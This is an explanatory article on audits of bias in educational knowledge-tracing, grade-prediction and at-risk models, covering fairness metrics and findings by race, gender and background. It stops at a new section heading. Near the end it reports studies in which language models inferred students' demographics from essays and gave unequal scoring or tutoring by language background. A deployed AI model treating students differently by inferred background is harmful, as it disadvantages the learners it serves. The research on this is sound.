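# Algorithmic bias in knowledge tracing, grade prediction and at-risk prediction: what studies of group disparities report

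## Student models and how their errors are compared between groups

Schools, colleges and makers of learning software use statistical models to estimate what students know, predict their grades, and identify those who look likely to fail or leave. Since about 2019, a growing number of researchers have conducted audits, which are studies of whether these models work as well for one group of students as for another. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, gender or disability that law or policy restricts as a basis for unequal treatment. Researchers have also compared rural students with urban ones and slow learners with fast ones.

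Studies differ on whether student models are biased. Borchers and Baker (2025), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, observe that the vast majority of published papers on the subject report bias, while some report almost none. Zambrano, Zhang and Baker (2024), in *Investigating Algorithmic Bias on Bayesian Knowledge Tracing and Carelessness Detectors*, checked a model on 5,856 students in one school district in the northeastern United States and found no evidence of bias. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four newer models on data from Eedi, a mathematics platform that records eligibility for free school meals (a British marker of poverty), and concluded that all four were biased against poorer students.

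Yet the gaps are about the same size. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest difference between two non-overlapping groups on any single attribute was 0.017 in the American district. On Eedi, the model scored 0.018 to 0.023 lower for poorer students than for the rest. The disagreement is therefore partly about how to describe a gap of about 0.02. But the results also differ in direction, since in the American district the model did very slightly better for economically disadvantaged students than for the others (0.783 against 0.779).

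### Three kinds of model

Researchers have looked for bias in knowledge tracing, grade prediction and at-risk prediction, the three kinds of model listed in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025). The models differ in their inputs, their outputs and how people act on the outputs.

Knowledge tracing runs inside practice software. It takes a student's sequence of right and wrong answers, each labeled with the skill it exercises, and estimates the probability that the student has mastered the skill or will get the next question right. The estimate is updated after every answer. The software keeps setting problems on a skill until the estimate passes a mastery threshold, often 0.95, and then moves the student on. If the estimate is too high, practice stops before the student knows the skill, and if it is too low, the student keeps doing problems that teach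 nothing new. MATHia, the mathematics program in the audit by Zambrano and colleagues, has worked this way for more than two decades and has over 600,000 users a year.

Grade prediction estimates a student's mark in a course or a whole degree from their record up to some date. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, describe a version for college admissions that predicts a grade average from high school grades, test scores, the number of extracurricular activities and features of the essay. Colleges can use such predictions to place students in courses, advise them on what to take next, or decide which applications to read in full. A prediction that is too low can steer a student away from a course they would have passed. Most of the fairness measures below need a yes-or-no outcome, so an auditor who starts from marks has to choose a cutoff. Dang and colleagues counted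 scores of 70 or more as a success in assessment data from the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, because almost 96% of submissions reached the official pass mark of 40.

At-risk models predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a student will fail, drop out or not graduate. When an institution puts such a model into use, it is called an early warning system. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a public college in Ontario, where a purchased platform chose the model and staff could see little of how it worked. The researchers could not experiment on the live system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records. The replica uses 46 pieces of information available at enrolment, including high school grades, English scores, citizenship, part of the postal code, age and gender. It produces a probability for each student, and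 those on the wrong side of a cutoff are put on an adviser's list, which determines who is offered help.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing, step by step

The classic form of knowledge tracing is Bayesian knowledge tracing, or BKT, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s. The model treats each skill as a switch that is either off (not known) or on (known). Nobody can see the switch, only the answers, so the model keeps a running probability that it is on. Badrinath, Wang and Pardos (2021), in *pyBKT*, a software library for fitting these models, set out the four parameters that each skill has:

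- $P(L_0)$, the chance that a student knows the skill before practice begins;
- $P(T)$, the chance of learning it at each practice opportunity;
- $P(G)$, the chance of guessing right without knowing it;
- $P(S)$, the chance of slipping, that is, of answering wrongly despite knowing it.

Write $k$ for $P(L_t)$, the current estimate that the student knows the skill. After a right answer the model applies Bayes' rule:

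$$P(L_t \mid \text{right}) = \frac{k\,(1-P(S))}{k\,(1-P(S)) + (1-k)\,P(G)}$$

The numerator is the chance of knowing the skill and not slipping. The denominator adds the other route to a right answer, a lucky guess. After a wrong answer the two routes are a slip and plain ignorance:

$$P(L_t \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{k\,P(S)}{k\,P(S) + (1-k)\,(1-P(G))}$$

Then comes the learning step, which allows for the chance that the student picked up the skill while working on the problem:

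$$P(L_{t+1}) = P(L_t \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1-P(L_t \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,P(T)$$

The standard model assumes that students don't forget, so a skill stays learned once they learn it. To predict the next answer, the model adds the probability that the student knows the skill and doesn't slip to the probability that the student doesn't know it but guesses correctly: $P(\text{right}) = k\,(1-P(S)) + (1-k)\,P(G)$.

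Badrinath and colleagues give values common for algebra skills: 0.08 for initial knowledge, 0.3 for learning, 0.15 for guessing and 0.05 for slipping. With these values, one right answer raises the estimate from 0.08 to 0.36, and the learning step then raises it to 0.55. A second right answer brings it to 0.92 and a third to 0.99, which is past the usual threshold, so practice ends after three problems. A wrong first answer would have cut the estimate to under 0.01, but because the learning rate is so high, the learning step would then have raised it to 0.30, well above its starting value.

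These equations don't include any information about a student's background. Differences between groups can still arise because the standard model uses the same parameters for every student on a given skill, as *Learning meets Assessment* (2018) states. Zambrano and colleagues point out that the fitted values may be closer to those of the largest groups, and will fit a group less well the further it is from the average. For example, if a student answers right, wrong, right, right, the algebra values give a final estimate of 0.98 and the software moves on. If this student actually learns more slowly, at a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the correct estimate is 0.90 and practice should have continued.

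Deep knowledge tracing replaces the switch and its four parameters with a neural network. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original model, DKT, a recurrent network that processes a student's answers one at a time and keeps a running summary. At each step, the network combines the old summary $h_{t-1}$ with the latest skill and whether the answer was right, $x_t$, to form a new summary, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$. From this it computes the probability of a right answer for every skill in the system. The summary is a long list of numbers with no assigned meaning, so researchers can't read "has mastered fractions" from it as they could from BKT. If they want a mastery estimate, they have to construct one. *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) does this by averaging the predicted chances of success over the questions a student answered on each skill.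 Unlike standard BKT, which treats skills as independent, the network can pick up patterns across skills. Later designs use an external memory or attention (a method of weighting past answers by relevance), and one of them, AKT, also learns how hard each question is.

Deep models usually predict answers better, though Badrinath and colleagues cite a study in which BKT matched DKT on several datasets once the researchers extended it to account for forgetting. Accounts differ on which kind is used more in practice. Zambrano and colleagues call BKT the most used and about as good as newer models at judging when a student has reached mastery, while Dang and colleagues write that deep models power modern systems. In *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, Abboud (2026) reports that specialised knowledge tracing models were more accurate than large language models at a small fraction of the cost.

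### Flags, misses and a trap in the vocabulary

An at-risk model can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. From here on, "positive" means flagged as at risk.

| | Student will fail or leave | Student will succeed |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Correctly flagged (true positive) | Wrongly flagged (false positive) |
| **Not flagged** | Missed student (false negative) | Correctly left alone (true negative) |

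When a model fails to flag a student who is at risk, the student is the one harmed, usually without knowing it. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case drawn from their fieldwork and data, in which an international student in his first semester is struggling in his third language. The model scores him as likely to succeed because most international students before him did. He is not on any list of at-risk students, and his adviser first learns of him when he fails to register for the next term.

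Students wrongly flagged as at risk may take the flag as a verdict that they do not belong. Instructors may also expect less of them and teach accordingly, which Kizilcec and Lee note can lower the students' performance. Wrong flags also give scarce advising appointments to students who do not need them, leaving fewer for those who do. The harm depends on what follows the flag. Being put on academic probation by mistake is much worse than being offered a tutor by mistake.

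Some papers use "positive" and "negative" the other way round, so readers have to convert the results before comparing them. In *Fairness Theatre*, "positive" means predicted to succeed, so a false positive is a missed student and a false negative is a wrongly flagged one. For one statistic, the AUC, the paper flips the scores back so that positive means at risk. Inside Higher Ed, reporting on a study of college-success prediction, also uses "false negative" for students whom a model expected to fail but who graduated. If a paper using this convention finds more false negatives among minority students, a reader who assumes the opposite convention will think the model misses more of those who need help, when it actually flags more of them wrongly. The remedy for one problem makes the other worse.

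Knowledge tracing has no flags. There, "positive" normally means a right answer.

### Measures at a single threshold

$Y=1$ means that a student will drop out, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model flags the student, and $A$ is the student's group. The model gives each student a risk score $s$ between 0 and 1 and flags the student if $s$ is above a threshold $t$, which somebody chooses.

Kizilcec and Lee use an imaginary course with 100 men and 80 women to distinguish the measures. In this course, 25 of the men and 40 of the women will drop out. The model flags 15 of those men and 24 of those women, and it also flags 15 men and 8 women who would have stayed.

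The base rate is the share of a group that actually has the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$$

Here it is 25% for men and 50% for women. It describes the students and would be the same under any model.

Statistical parity asks that the model flag the same share of each group, whatever happens to them afterwards:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

The course fails parity because 30% of men and 40% of women are flagged, but whether that is a fault is debatable. In *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019) object that if women really do drop out more, a model that satisfied parity could not reflect the difference, and so could not direct enough help to them. Kizilcec and Lee find parity more fitting when the action that follows a flag harms the student.

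Equal opportunity looks only at students who will drop out and asks that the model catch the same share of them in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b)$$

This share is the true positive rate. It is 60% for both men and women in the course, so a struggling student has the same chance of being noticed either way. Equalized odds adds the same demand for students who will succeed:

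$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, A=b)$$

The false positive rate is 20% for both groups, so the model also satisfies equalized odds in this course. When a model does not satisfy it, auditors often report a single number, the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

Swapping "positive" and "negative" does not change what equalized odds and statistical parity require, but it does change what equal opportunity requires. When success is labeled positive, equal opportunity requires a model to be equally accurate across groups for students who will succeed. It no longer limits group differences in how often the model misses students who will fail.

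Calibration asks whether a score means what it says in every group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid s=p, A=a) = p$$

If a model is calibrated for both men and women, about 30% of the students in each group with a score of 0.3 should drop out. A looser criterion, which Kizilcec and Lee call sufficiency, requires that the same share of flagged students drop out in each group. In the course, half of the flagged men and three-quarters of the flagged women drop out, so an adviser would be right to take a woman's flag more seriously. The model satisfies equalized odds but not sufficiency, and mathematicians have proved that such conflicts are unavoidable for any imperfect model when the groups' dropout rates differ.

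A model can pass the test on flags alone and still distribute help very unevenly. Kizilcec and Lee point out that, with the same base rates, a model could flag every man, of whom 25% drop out, and a handful of women chosen so that 25% of them drop out too. The flags would be equally accurate for both groups, but nearly all the help would go to men.

### Measures across all thresholds

Every flag depends on the threshold, and an auditor often does not know which one a college will choose. Lowering it catches more of the students who will drop out and wrongly flags more of those who will not. The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots this exchange, with the false positive rate along the bottom, the true positive rate up the side, and one point for each threshold:

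$$\bigl(P(s>t \mid Y=0),\; P(s>t \mid Y=1)\bigr) \quad \text{for every } t$$

$\text{ROC}(x)$ is the height of the curve where the false positive rate is $x$. A curve that climbs steeply near the left edge indicates a good model, since the model correctly flags many students and wrongly flags few.

The AUC is the area under the curve:

$$\text{AUC} = \int_0^1 \text{ROC}(x)\,dx = P(s_{+} > s_{-})$$

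The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, counting ties as half. The BKT model in the American district had an AUC of 0.782. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it would predict a higher chance of success for the right one about 78% of the time.

Auditors compute an AUC for each group and compare them. This is simple, but it can miss a shift in one group's scores relative to another's, because a group's AUC depends only on how its members rank against each other. If 0.1 were added to every woman's risk score, the women's AUC would stay the same, but the model might flag many more of them at a fixed threshold.

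Gardner and colleagues raised a different problem with subtracting one AUC from another: two groups' ROC curves can cross. Suppose the men's curve runs above the women's on the left of the plot, enclosing an area of 0.03, and below it on the right, enclosing another 0.03. The difference between the AUCs is then zero. But a college with few advisers flags only the students with the highest scores. Those scores correspond to the left end of the plot, where the model identifies at-risk students better among men than among women.

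Their remedy was ABROCA, the Absolute Between-ROC Area, which counts every stretch between the curves as positive:

$$\text{ABROCA} = \int_0^1 \bigl|\text{ROC}_b(x) - \text{ROC}_c(x)\bigr|\,dx$$

The subscripts stand for a baseline group, usually the majority, and a comparison group. ABROCA is 0.06 in the example. It is zero only when the curves coincide, and it equals the difference in AUC when they never cross. The 2019 paper writes the variable of integration as the threshold, but the area it shades between the curves runs along the false positive rate, as it does here. The paper also says that ABROCA mostly falls between 0.5 and 1, which must be a mistake, since the averages it reports are between 0.018 and 0.035.

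Those averages come from five dropout models that Gardner and colleagues ran on 44 massive open online courses, comparing men and women. In one business course, a neural network's ROC curves for men and women crossed four times, and its ABROCA was 0.043. A classification tree, which sorts students by a series of yes-or-no splits, had an ABROCA of 0.013 on the same course. ABROCA doesn't show which group has the less accurate predictions, so auditors usually report each group's AUC with it. Chance can only raise ABROCA, which matters in small samples.

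The measures use different scales. Dang and colleagues applied four of them to a single DKT model on Eedi, comparing students eligible for free school meals with the rest. The groups differed by 0.115 on statistical parity, by 0.090 on equalized odds, and by 0.018 on both AUC and ABROCA. The statistical parity difference is less alarming given that the groups' true rates of correct answers, 53% and 60%, also differed by seven points.

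### Four positions

Some researchers hold that the models fail disadvantaged students more often than others, and Inside Higher Ed summarises earlier work as finding that most student-success algorithms wrongly predict failure more often for graduates from racial minorities. Others, most clearly Zambrano and colleagues, answer that the differences are too small to matter in a well-built system with plenty of data. A more sceptical view is that most studies are too small to tell. Borchers and Baker show that a model can appear biased by chance even when it serves groups equally well, and *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* adds that researchers who report fair models have typically not considered whether their studies could have detected an unfair one.

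These camps overlap. Ryan Baker co-wrote the paper that introduced ABROCA, the audit that found near-equality, and the warning about chance.

The remaining position is that equal accuracy is the wrong test, because a model's predictions affect students through the decisions based on them, and students may fare unequally under those decisions even when the predictions look equally good. This position starts from a 2019 simulation by Doroudi and Brunskill. According to Dang and colleagues, the simulation showed that mastery decisions can be inequitable when the underlying model misdescribes how students learn.

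## The case that models fail disadvantaged students more often

In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn reviewed the published audits group by group to find which students the models had served badly. People who argue that disadvantaged students get worse predictions usually start from this review. Bird, Castleman and Song (2023) cite it in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* when they write that researchers have found bias in nearly all the cases they examined.

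Baker and Hawn call a model biased when it performs substantially better or worse for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended that. They consider the problem old because researchers have documented bias in educational tests since the 1960s. They concede that education has fewer reported cases of harm to real people than criminal justice or health care.

The case rests on historical inequality as well as error rates. Models learn from the records of earlier students. In *Inside the Black Box*, Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024) point out that segregated schools, unequal funding, harsher punishment of Black and Latino pupils and gaps in family wealth all shaped those records. A model trained to predict graduation therefore also learns patterns of unequal opportunity. It may then predict failure for a Black or Hispanic student who would have graduated, and a college that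 acts on the prediction can help cause that failure.

### What the audits found for each group

Most of the research has focused on race, gender and nationality. Baker and Hawn describe seven studies of race in models that predict dropout, graduation or grades. Six found some difference between racial groups. The seventh found only very minor gaps in a school dropout model, and Baker and Hawn suggest that the model's inputs may have included stand-ins for race.

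Anderson, Boodhwani and Baker (2019), in *Assessing the Fairness of Graduation Predictions*, trained five kinds of model on more than 14,000 students at a public university. The models more often predicted failure for Latino students who went on to graduate, and more often predicted graduation for White students who did not. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2021 study of dropout at a large American research university. Among students who were neither White nor Asian, their models correctly identified a smaller share of those who stayed and a larger share of those who left. The same was true among on-campus students who were first-generation or had high financial need.

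In both studies, the models wrongly flagged disadvantaged students more often and missed them less often. These students therefore get more of the help if a flag leads to tutoring, but more of the harm if it leads to advice to pick an easier major.

The results on gender support the claim much less well. Anderson and colleagues' models wrongly predicted failure more often for men. A course-grade model that Lee and Kizilcec tested in 2020 also did worse for men, and so did one of the models that Kai and colleagues built in 2017 to predict who would stay in an online college program. Other studies found gaps of about one percentage point that changed direction from one algorithm to the next. People who say that models fail disadvantaged students don't usually mean men, though men are arguably the disadvantaged group where women do better in college.

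For other groups Baker and Hawn often had only one or two studies to go on:

- Kai and colleagues' model worked well for everyone but slightly better for students whose parents had not attended college, which is the reverse of what the position predicts.
- A 2020 study of course outcomes found that models generally predicted too much success for students with disabilities, so the likelier error was to miss a student who needed help. The evidence that prediction quality itself differed was weak.
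- Models trained in schools with many poor pupils worked less well in other schools, while models from other schools worked equally well in the poor ones. The differences were small.
- Models of high school graduation and test scores lost some accuracy when researchers trained them on students without close family in the military and tried them on students with such family, or the other way round.
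- A model of exam achievement trained on American data worked well in other rich countries and less well in poorer ones.

Baker and Hawn found no studies of bias against many groups, including non-binary and transgender students, religious minorities and the children of migrant workers. Only Anderson and colleagues had studied Indigenous students, and their sample of 44 was too small for stable results. The groups that researchers did study were often very broad. The audits treat Asian Americans as one population, for example, although the category includes the children of both Japanese engineers and Cambodian refugees. Almost all the papers also had authors working in the United States, so they provide little evidence about groups elsewhere, such as Travellers in Britain or Kurdish families in Scandinavia.

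Baker and Hawn conclude from the studies they review that models trained on one group tend to perform worse on a new group. This is a narrower conclusion than the one others cite them for. It implies that models perform worse for disadvantaged students only if developers mostly train them on advantaged students. Baker and Hawn think developers often do, and much of the review explains why.

### How bias enters

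They argue that most of the problem starts before anyone fits a model. The simplest cause is an unrepresentative sample. A model trained only on data from suburban middle-class children might work for poor children in a city, but there is no reason to expect it to. Researchers usually end up with such samples for practical reasons. Some city school districts make research slow and expensive, some rural districts are hard to reach, and some schools are too poor to keep good data. Students with less access to learning software also generate less data, so the software improves fastest for those who already use it most.

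Even a complete dataset may include too few students from small groups. Anderson and colleagues had data on every undergraduate at their university, but only 44 were Indigenous. Baker and Hawn recommend pooling data across institutions and collecting more from small groups.

Biased labels are harder to deal with. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Suppose a school wants to predict which students will be violent, but its staff write up Black students for behaviour they overlook in White students. The model learns to predict the write-ups. An auditor then compares its predictions with those same records, finds them equally accurate for both groups, and approves the model. No fairness measure computed from those records can detect the bias. Dropout and graduation labels are safer because recording who got a degree requires little judgment. Course grades fall in between.

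Baker and Hawn also describe errors from mixing populations. In a 2014 study, Ocumpaugh and colleagues trained models to detect boredom, confusion and other emotions from students' behaviour in learning software. A model trained on urban, suburban and rural students together worked better for the urban and suburban students than for the rural ones. Race and income could not fully explain this gap, because the rural students resembled the suburban ones in race and the urban ones in income.

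Finally, a school can misuse a model that was sound for its original purpose, for instance by grading participation with a tool meant to identify disengaged students.

Because many problems arise early, Baker and Hawn doubt that adjusting an algorithm afterwards can help much if the right data were never collected. Later audits with large datasets partly test this account, with mixed results.

### Graduates whom the models expected to fail

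Gándara and colleagues used a federal survey that followed a national sample of Americans who were in tenth grade in 2002. They kept the 15,244 who attended four-year colleges and predicted who would hold a bachelor's degree eight years after expected high school graduation. The models had 27 inputs of the kind colleges commonly use, including grades, family background, race and features of the high school. They trained four standard kinds of model on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest, then repeated this with 30 different random splits. The main results leave out students with missing data. Average accuracy was 77% and hardly differed among the four kinds of model.

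The errors fell very differently on different groups. These are the results for one of the models, a random forest, which combines the votes of many classification trees:

| Group | Actually graduated | Graduates predicted to fail (wrongly flagged) | Non-graduates predicted to graduate (missed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 6% | 73% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% |
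| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% |

In a national sample, Black students who would graduate were about 1.6 times as likely as White students to get a prediction of failure, and more than three times as likely as Asian students. The risk for Hispanic students was slightly higher than for Black students. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for the position.

But the gaps in the last column are larger and run in the opposite direction. Among students who would not finish, the model missed about two-thirds of the White students and only a third of the Black students. Gándara and colleagues say in their summary that the models make more errors for Black and Hispanic students. The table doesn't quite support that, because the groups differ much more in the kind of error than in the number of errors. Weighting each group's two error rates by its graduation rate gives an overall accuracy of about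 73% for White students, 75% for Black students, and 76% for both Asian and Hispanic students.

Gándara and colleagues say that which kind of error is worse depends on how a college uses the prediction. In admissions, a wrong prediction of failure could keep a Black applicant out. In course advising, it could steer a student towards subjects that staff consider easier. But if the college uses predictions to assign tutoring, the same error gives Black and Hispanic students extra help, while struggling White and Asian students go without. Even then, they warn, staff may come to treat minority students as likely to fail.

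The team also tried four corrections on the random forest:

- Reweighting gave more influence in training to successful students from the disadvantaged groups. It changed little.
- A method called the disparate impact remover altered other inputs, such as native language and family composition, so that they revealed less about race. It narrowed the gaps, most noticeably for Black students.
- Exponentiated gradient reduction built a fairness requirement into the training itself. It worked best and reduced the gaps on all four of the measures that the team used.
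- A meta-classifier, which uses a further model to adjust the first one's predictions, narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in the share of each group predicted to graduate.

None of the methods removed the differences. The first three lowered accuracy by at most one or two percentage points. The meta-classifier raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is strange for a fairness correction because four ordinary models had all reached only about 77% on the same data. That result would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

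If the models had gone wrong because they were trained on too few successful Black and Hispanic students, as Baker and Hawn's account would suggest, giving those students more weight should have helped. It did not, and Gándara and colleagues conclude that this shortage was not a key source of the gap.

The students in this survey were choosing colleges around 2004, and no college used these models. The results also varied much more across random splits of the data for Black and Hispanic students than for White students, so a college that trained a single model might see gaps quite different from the averages.

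### Students at risk whom the models overlooked

Bird and colleagues had far more data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about which students models fail more often. They worked with Virginia's community colleges, which are open-access two-year institutions, and built two models using logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. One model predicted whether a student would earn at least a C in a course, using 287 inputs and 5.2 million records, each covering one student in one course. The other used the records of about 386,000 students to predict whether a student would complete a degree or certificate within six years. Neither model used race as an input.

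The researchers cared most about calibration, meaning whether Black and White students with the same score had the same chance of success. In the course model, they did not. If the colleges had offered help to everyone in the bottom 30% of scores, 53.8% of the White students in that group would have passed without it, compared with 47.2% of the Black students. The model overestimated Black students' chances of success and underestimated White students' chances. Some Black students just above the cutoff would have received no help although they were at greater risk than White students just below it.

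To measure this, Bird and colleagues borrowed a procedure from a study of racial bias in health care. They started with a list of all students who scored below the cutoff for help. If the Black students on the list succeeded less often than the White students on it, the researchers added the next-lowest-scoring Black student and removed the highest-scoring White student. They repeated the swap until the two groups succeeded equally often. When the cutoff selected the bottom tenth of scores, the corrected list had 23% more Black students and 14% fewer White students than the model's list. The share of all Black students who were selected rose from 14.1% to 17.3%, so about three in every hundred Black students would have received help under the corrected list but not under the model's.

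The size of the degree model's bias depended heavily on the cutoff. The correction added only 4.4% more Black students to the list when it covered the bottom half of scores, but the bias was nearly four times as large for the bottom tenth.

The procedure probably overstates the problem somewhat. It compares the average success of everyone below the cutoff, and Black students were more concentrated among the lowest scores. Their average would be lower even if Black and White students with the same score were equally likely to succeed. This matters less for the course model, where Black students did worse than White students within almost every narrow band of scores. It matters more for the degree model, where the two groups looked fairly close within the lower and middle bands, and their success rates in the bottom 30% were 4.1% and 3.4%.

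Bird and colleagues' conclusion contradicted earlier studies, but not because Virginia was different. When they checked by computing the kind of error rate the earlier studies had used, they got the same result as those studies. The course model identified 52% of the White students who would not complete a course and about 60% of the Black students who would not, so by that measure Black students were more likely to be offered help.

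Both findings can be true at once. Black students in Virginia completed 69% of their courses, compared with 80% for White students. Black students also had lower grades on average, so more of them fell below any given cutoff. For that reason alone, the model correctly flags more of the Black students who will fail and wrongly flags more of those who will pass. But their scores were not low enough to reflect the full difference in risk, so near the cutoff the model still flagged some White students ahead of Black students who needed help more.

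Bird and colleagues also looked for the cause of the bias, which few audits do. They tested the sampling explanation by removing other students from the training data until Black students made up half of it. The course model's bias barely changed, and the degree model's bias grew for the students at highest risk. Because Black and White students might have been choosing subjects of different difficulty, they also fitted separate models for the most popular courses and programs. That didn't reduce the bias either.

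The length of a student's enrollment did make a difference. The model has no college grades or credits for first-term students, and the bias among them was more than double that among returning students. Black students were more likely to be in their first term, by 17% in the course data and 25% in the degree data, because fewer of them stayed enrolled. Even with separate models for each race, the records generally predicted White students' success better. Bird and colleagues suspect that colleges have collected more of the information that matters for White students than of what matters for Black students, and they suggest adding high school transcripts or surveys.

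This supports Baker and Hawn's view that the data are at fault, but not their emphasis on the number of students. Virginia's records included plenty of Black students but contained too little information about each one. In Anderson and colleagues' study, however, which had only 44 Indigenous students, small numbers are the more likely explanation.

The two models also had lower AUCs for Black students, by 3% and 1.5%. With samples this large, the differences can't be due to chance, but other researchers dismiss gaps about this small, so the practical case for bias in Virginia depends on calibration.

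### Gaps that change from course to course

The studies described so far each report a single result for a whole college system or country. In *Towards Fair Educational Data Mining*, Hu and Rangwala built a separate model for each of 61 courses at George Mason University in Virginia, using ten years of records from five majors. They counted students as at risk if their grade in the course would fall below a B. The models used only grades from earlier courses, with no information about race or gender.

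Ordinary logistic regression flagged men and women at rates that differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points. The gap between Black students and everyone else averaged 10 points across the five majors, ranging from under 3 in psychology to 14 in civil engineering. The civil engineering figure is unreliable because the major had only 27 Black students in ten years. About 15% of the data was set aside for testing, so even if all 27 had taken a course, its test set would contain only about four of them.

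In some courses, the models flagged women more often than men, even though women had the higher average grade across the university (3.15 versus 2.86). In at least one biology course, men were more often at risk, but the model rated women as the greater risk. A college that checked only its overall figures would miss these course-level patterns.

Baker and Hawn summarise the study as showing that the models generally perform worse for Black students, which goes further than the evidence. Hu and Rangwala measured how often the models flagged each group, which is a test of statistical parity, but did not report how often the flags were wrong for each group. More Black students may have been flagged because more of them were going to get low grades, so the results don't show whether Black students were wrongly flagged more often or missed more often. Hu and Rangwala are concerned that students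 who learn they were flagged may become discouraged and give up. Their corrected model cut the gender gap from 7.3 points to about 1, and average accuracy fell from 73% to 69%.

The dropout study by Gardner and colleagues, which introduced ABROCA, has a similar problem with direction. They trained five models on about 3.1 million learners in earlier runs of 44 online courses and tested them on 1.1 million in the latest runs, using activity from the first three weeks. For all five models, the gap between men and women was largest in courses where men made up either a very high share of the students or less than about 45% of them. Models that used assignment and forum data along with activity counts had smaller gaps than models that used only a handful of activity counts.

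Baker and Hawn report that several of these models did worse for women. The ABROCA averages that Gardner and colleagues published can't be used to confirm this, because they measure the size of the gap between groups but not which group the model did worse for. They also don't show whether the models missed women who were about to leave or wrongly flagged women who were going to stay. Gardner and colleagues also guessed each learner's gender from their name and dropped learners whose names were ambiguous.

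Gardner and colleagues found no correlation between a model's accuracy and its ABROCA, and took this as a sign that fairness need not reduce accuracy. However, the model with the smallest average gap was also the least accurate, with an AUC of 0.558, and a model that is close to guessing for everybody will perform about equally poorly for men and women.

### Predicting grades before there are any

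Bird and colleagues' result for first-term students suggests that the timing of a prediction matters. In *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which a university predicts first-term grades from what it knows when students arrive. Colleges want predictions that early. In one survey, a third of American universities said they used early warning systems to intervene within the first six weeks.

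The data covered 2,457 students who entered a private university in a Japanese city in 2016 or 2017. The models estimated each student's chance of a first-term grade average below 2.0 (a C) from inputs that included gender, age, home prefecture, high school grades, type of entrance examination and scores on basic tests in English, Japanese and mathematics. Japanese universities rarely record race or family income, so the study compared groups of students with higher and lower risk of poor grades. Its results therefore don't transfer directly to the American debate about race.

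The models had a lower AUC for the higher-risk groups. Among students they rated as fairly safe, the models also underestimated the risk for those from the higher-risk groups but not for those from the lower-risk groups. Apart from their group, nothing in these students' records looks alarming, so an adviser working from the models' ratings would not call them.

The university also gave every new student a commercial test of general skills such as teamwork and problem solving, which produced 33 scores per student in the first month. Adding these scores improved the predictions slightly for everyone but did not change the gap. More data narrows the gap only if it includes information the model lacked about the students whose results it predicts poorly.

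In 2020, Yu, Li and colleagues predicted American undergraduates' grades from institutional records, clicks in learning software, and surveys. Baker and Hawn report that the study's models with access to students' backgrounds wrongly predicted worse results for several racial groups and for first-generation, poorer and international students. The problem lessened when the models had only clicks and survey answers. Gándara and colleagues read the study as showing that every source except clicks led to more wrong predictions of failure for students who succeeded from at least one minority group. Yanagiura and colleagues report that adding clicks or surveys to the institutional records did not make the predictions fairer.

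These summaries disagree slightly about surveys, but their findings on click data are compatible. Data on what students do in the software seems to produce fairer predictions when used alone, but it doesn't cancel the effect of background data when a model has both. The students harmed by the errors here were those wrongly flagged, who could have passed but whom an adviser might have talked out of trying. Bird and colleagues group two further studies with these, one by Jeong and colleagues (2021) and Jiang and Pardos's *Towards Equity and Algorithmic Fairness in Student Grade Prediction* (2021), which also compares ways of correcting the problem.

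### Newer models

In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) studied the prediction of at-risk students in Advanced Placement statistics, a college-level course offered in American high schools. They argue that the push for earlier and more accurate warnings has made bias worse, because developers rely on demographic data early in a course, when there is little schoolwork to learn from. Their explanation fits the results from Virginia and Japan, where predictions made with little or no record of college work were the least fair.

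Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could in principle make the same predictions from a student's essays, messages and records. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews 70 empirical studies of these models in education and lists bias among the risks. But the audits that compare groups of students have mostly examined marking and tutoring rather than forecasts of who will fail or leave, so their results are at best indirect evidence about prediction.

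*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) describes an experiment with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers had it score essays and, separately, guess each writer's gender and whether English was their first language. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about gender 86% to 96% of the time and about first language 75% to 87% of the time. Its scoring errors differed between native and non-native speakers whether or not it had correctly identified the writer's language background, but the difference was larger when it had.

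*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sensitivity to language in tutoring. The study had five language models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and varied only the student's stated background. Cues about first language and immigration changed the quality of the tutoring more than cues about gender or family income did. The smallest model was the most consistent, and the four more capable models all showed wide gaps.

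None of the college models above could process essays. Hu and Rangwala could exclude race and gender from their models' inputs by removing two columns, even if earlier grades still carried traces of both. A language model that processes students' writing may infer their background from it, and a college that removed those columns could not easily tell whether the model had done this.

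## The case that the differences are small

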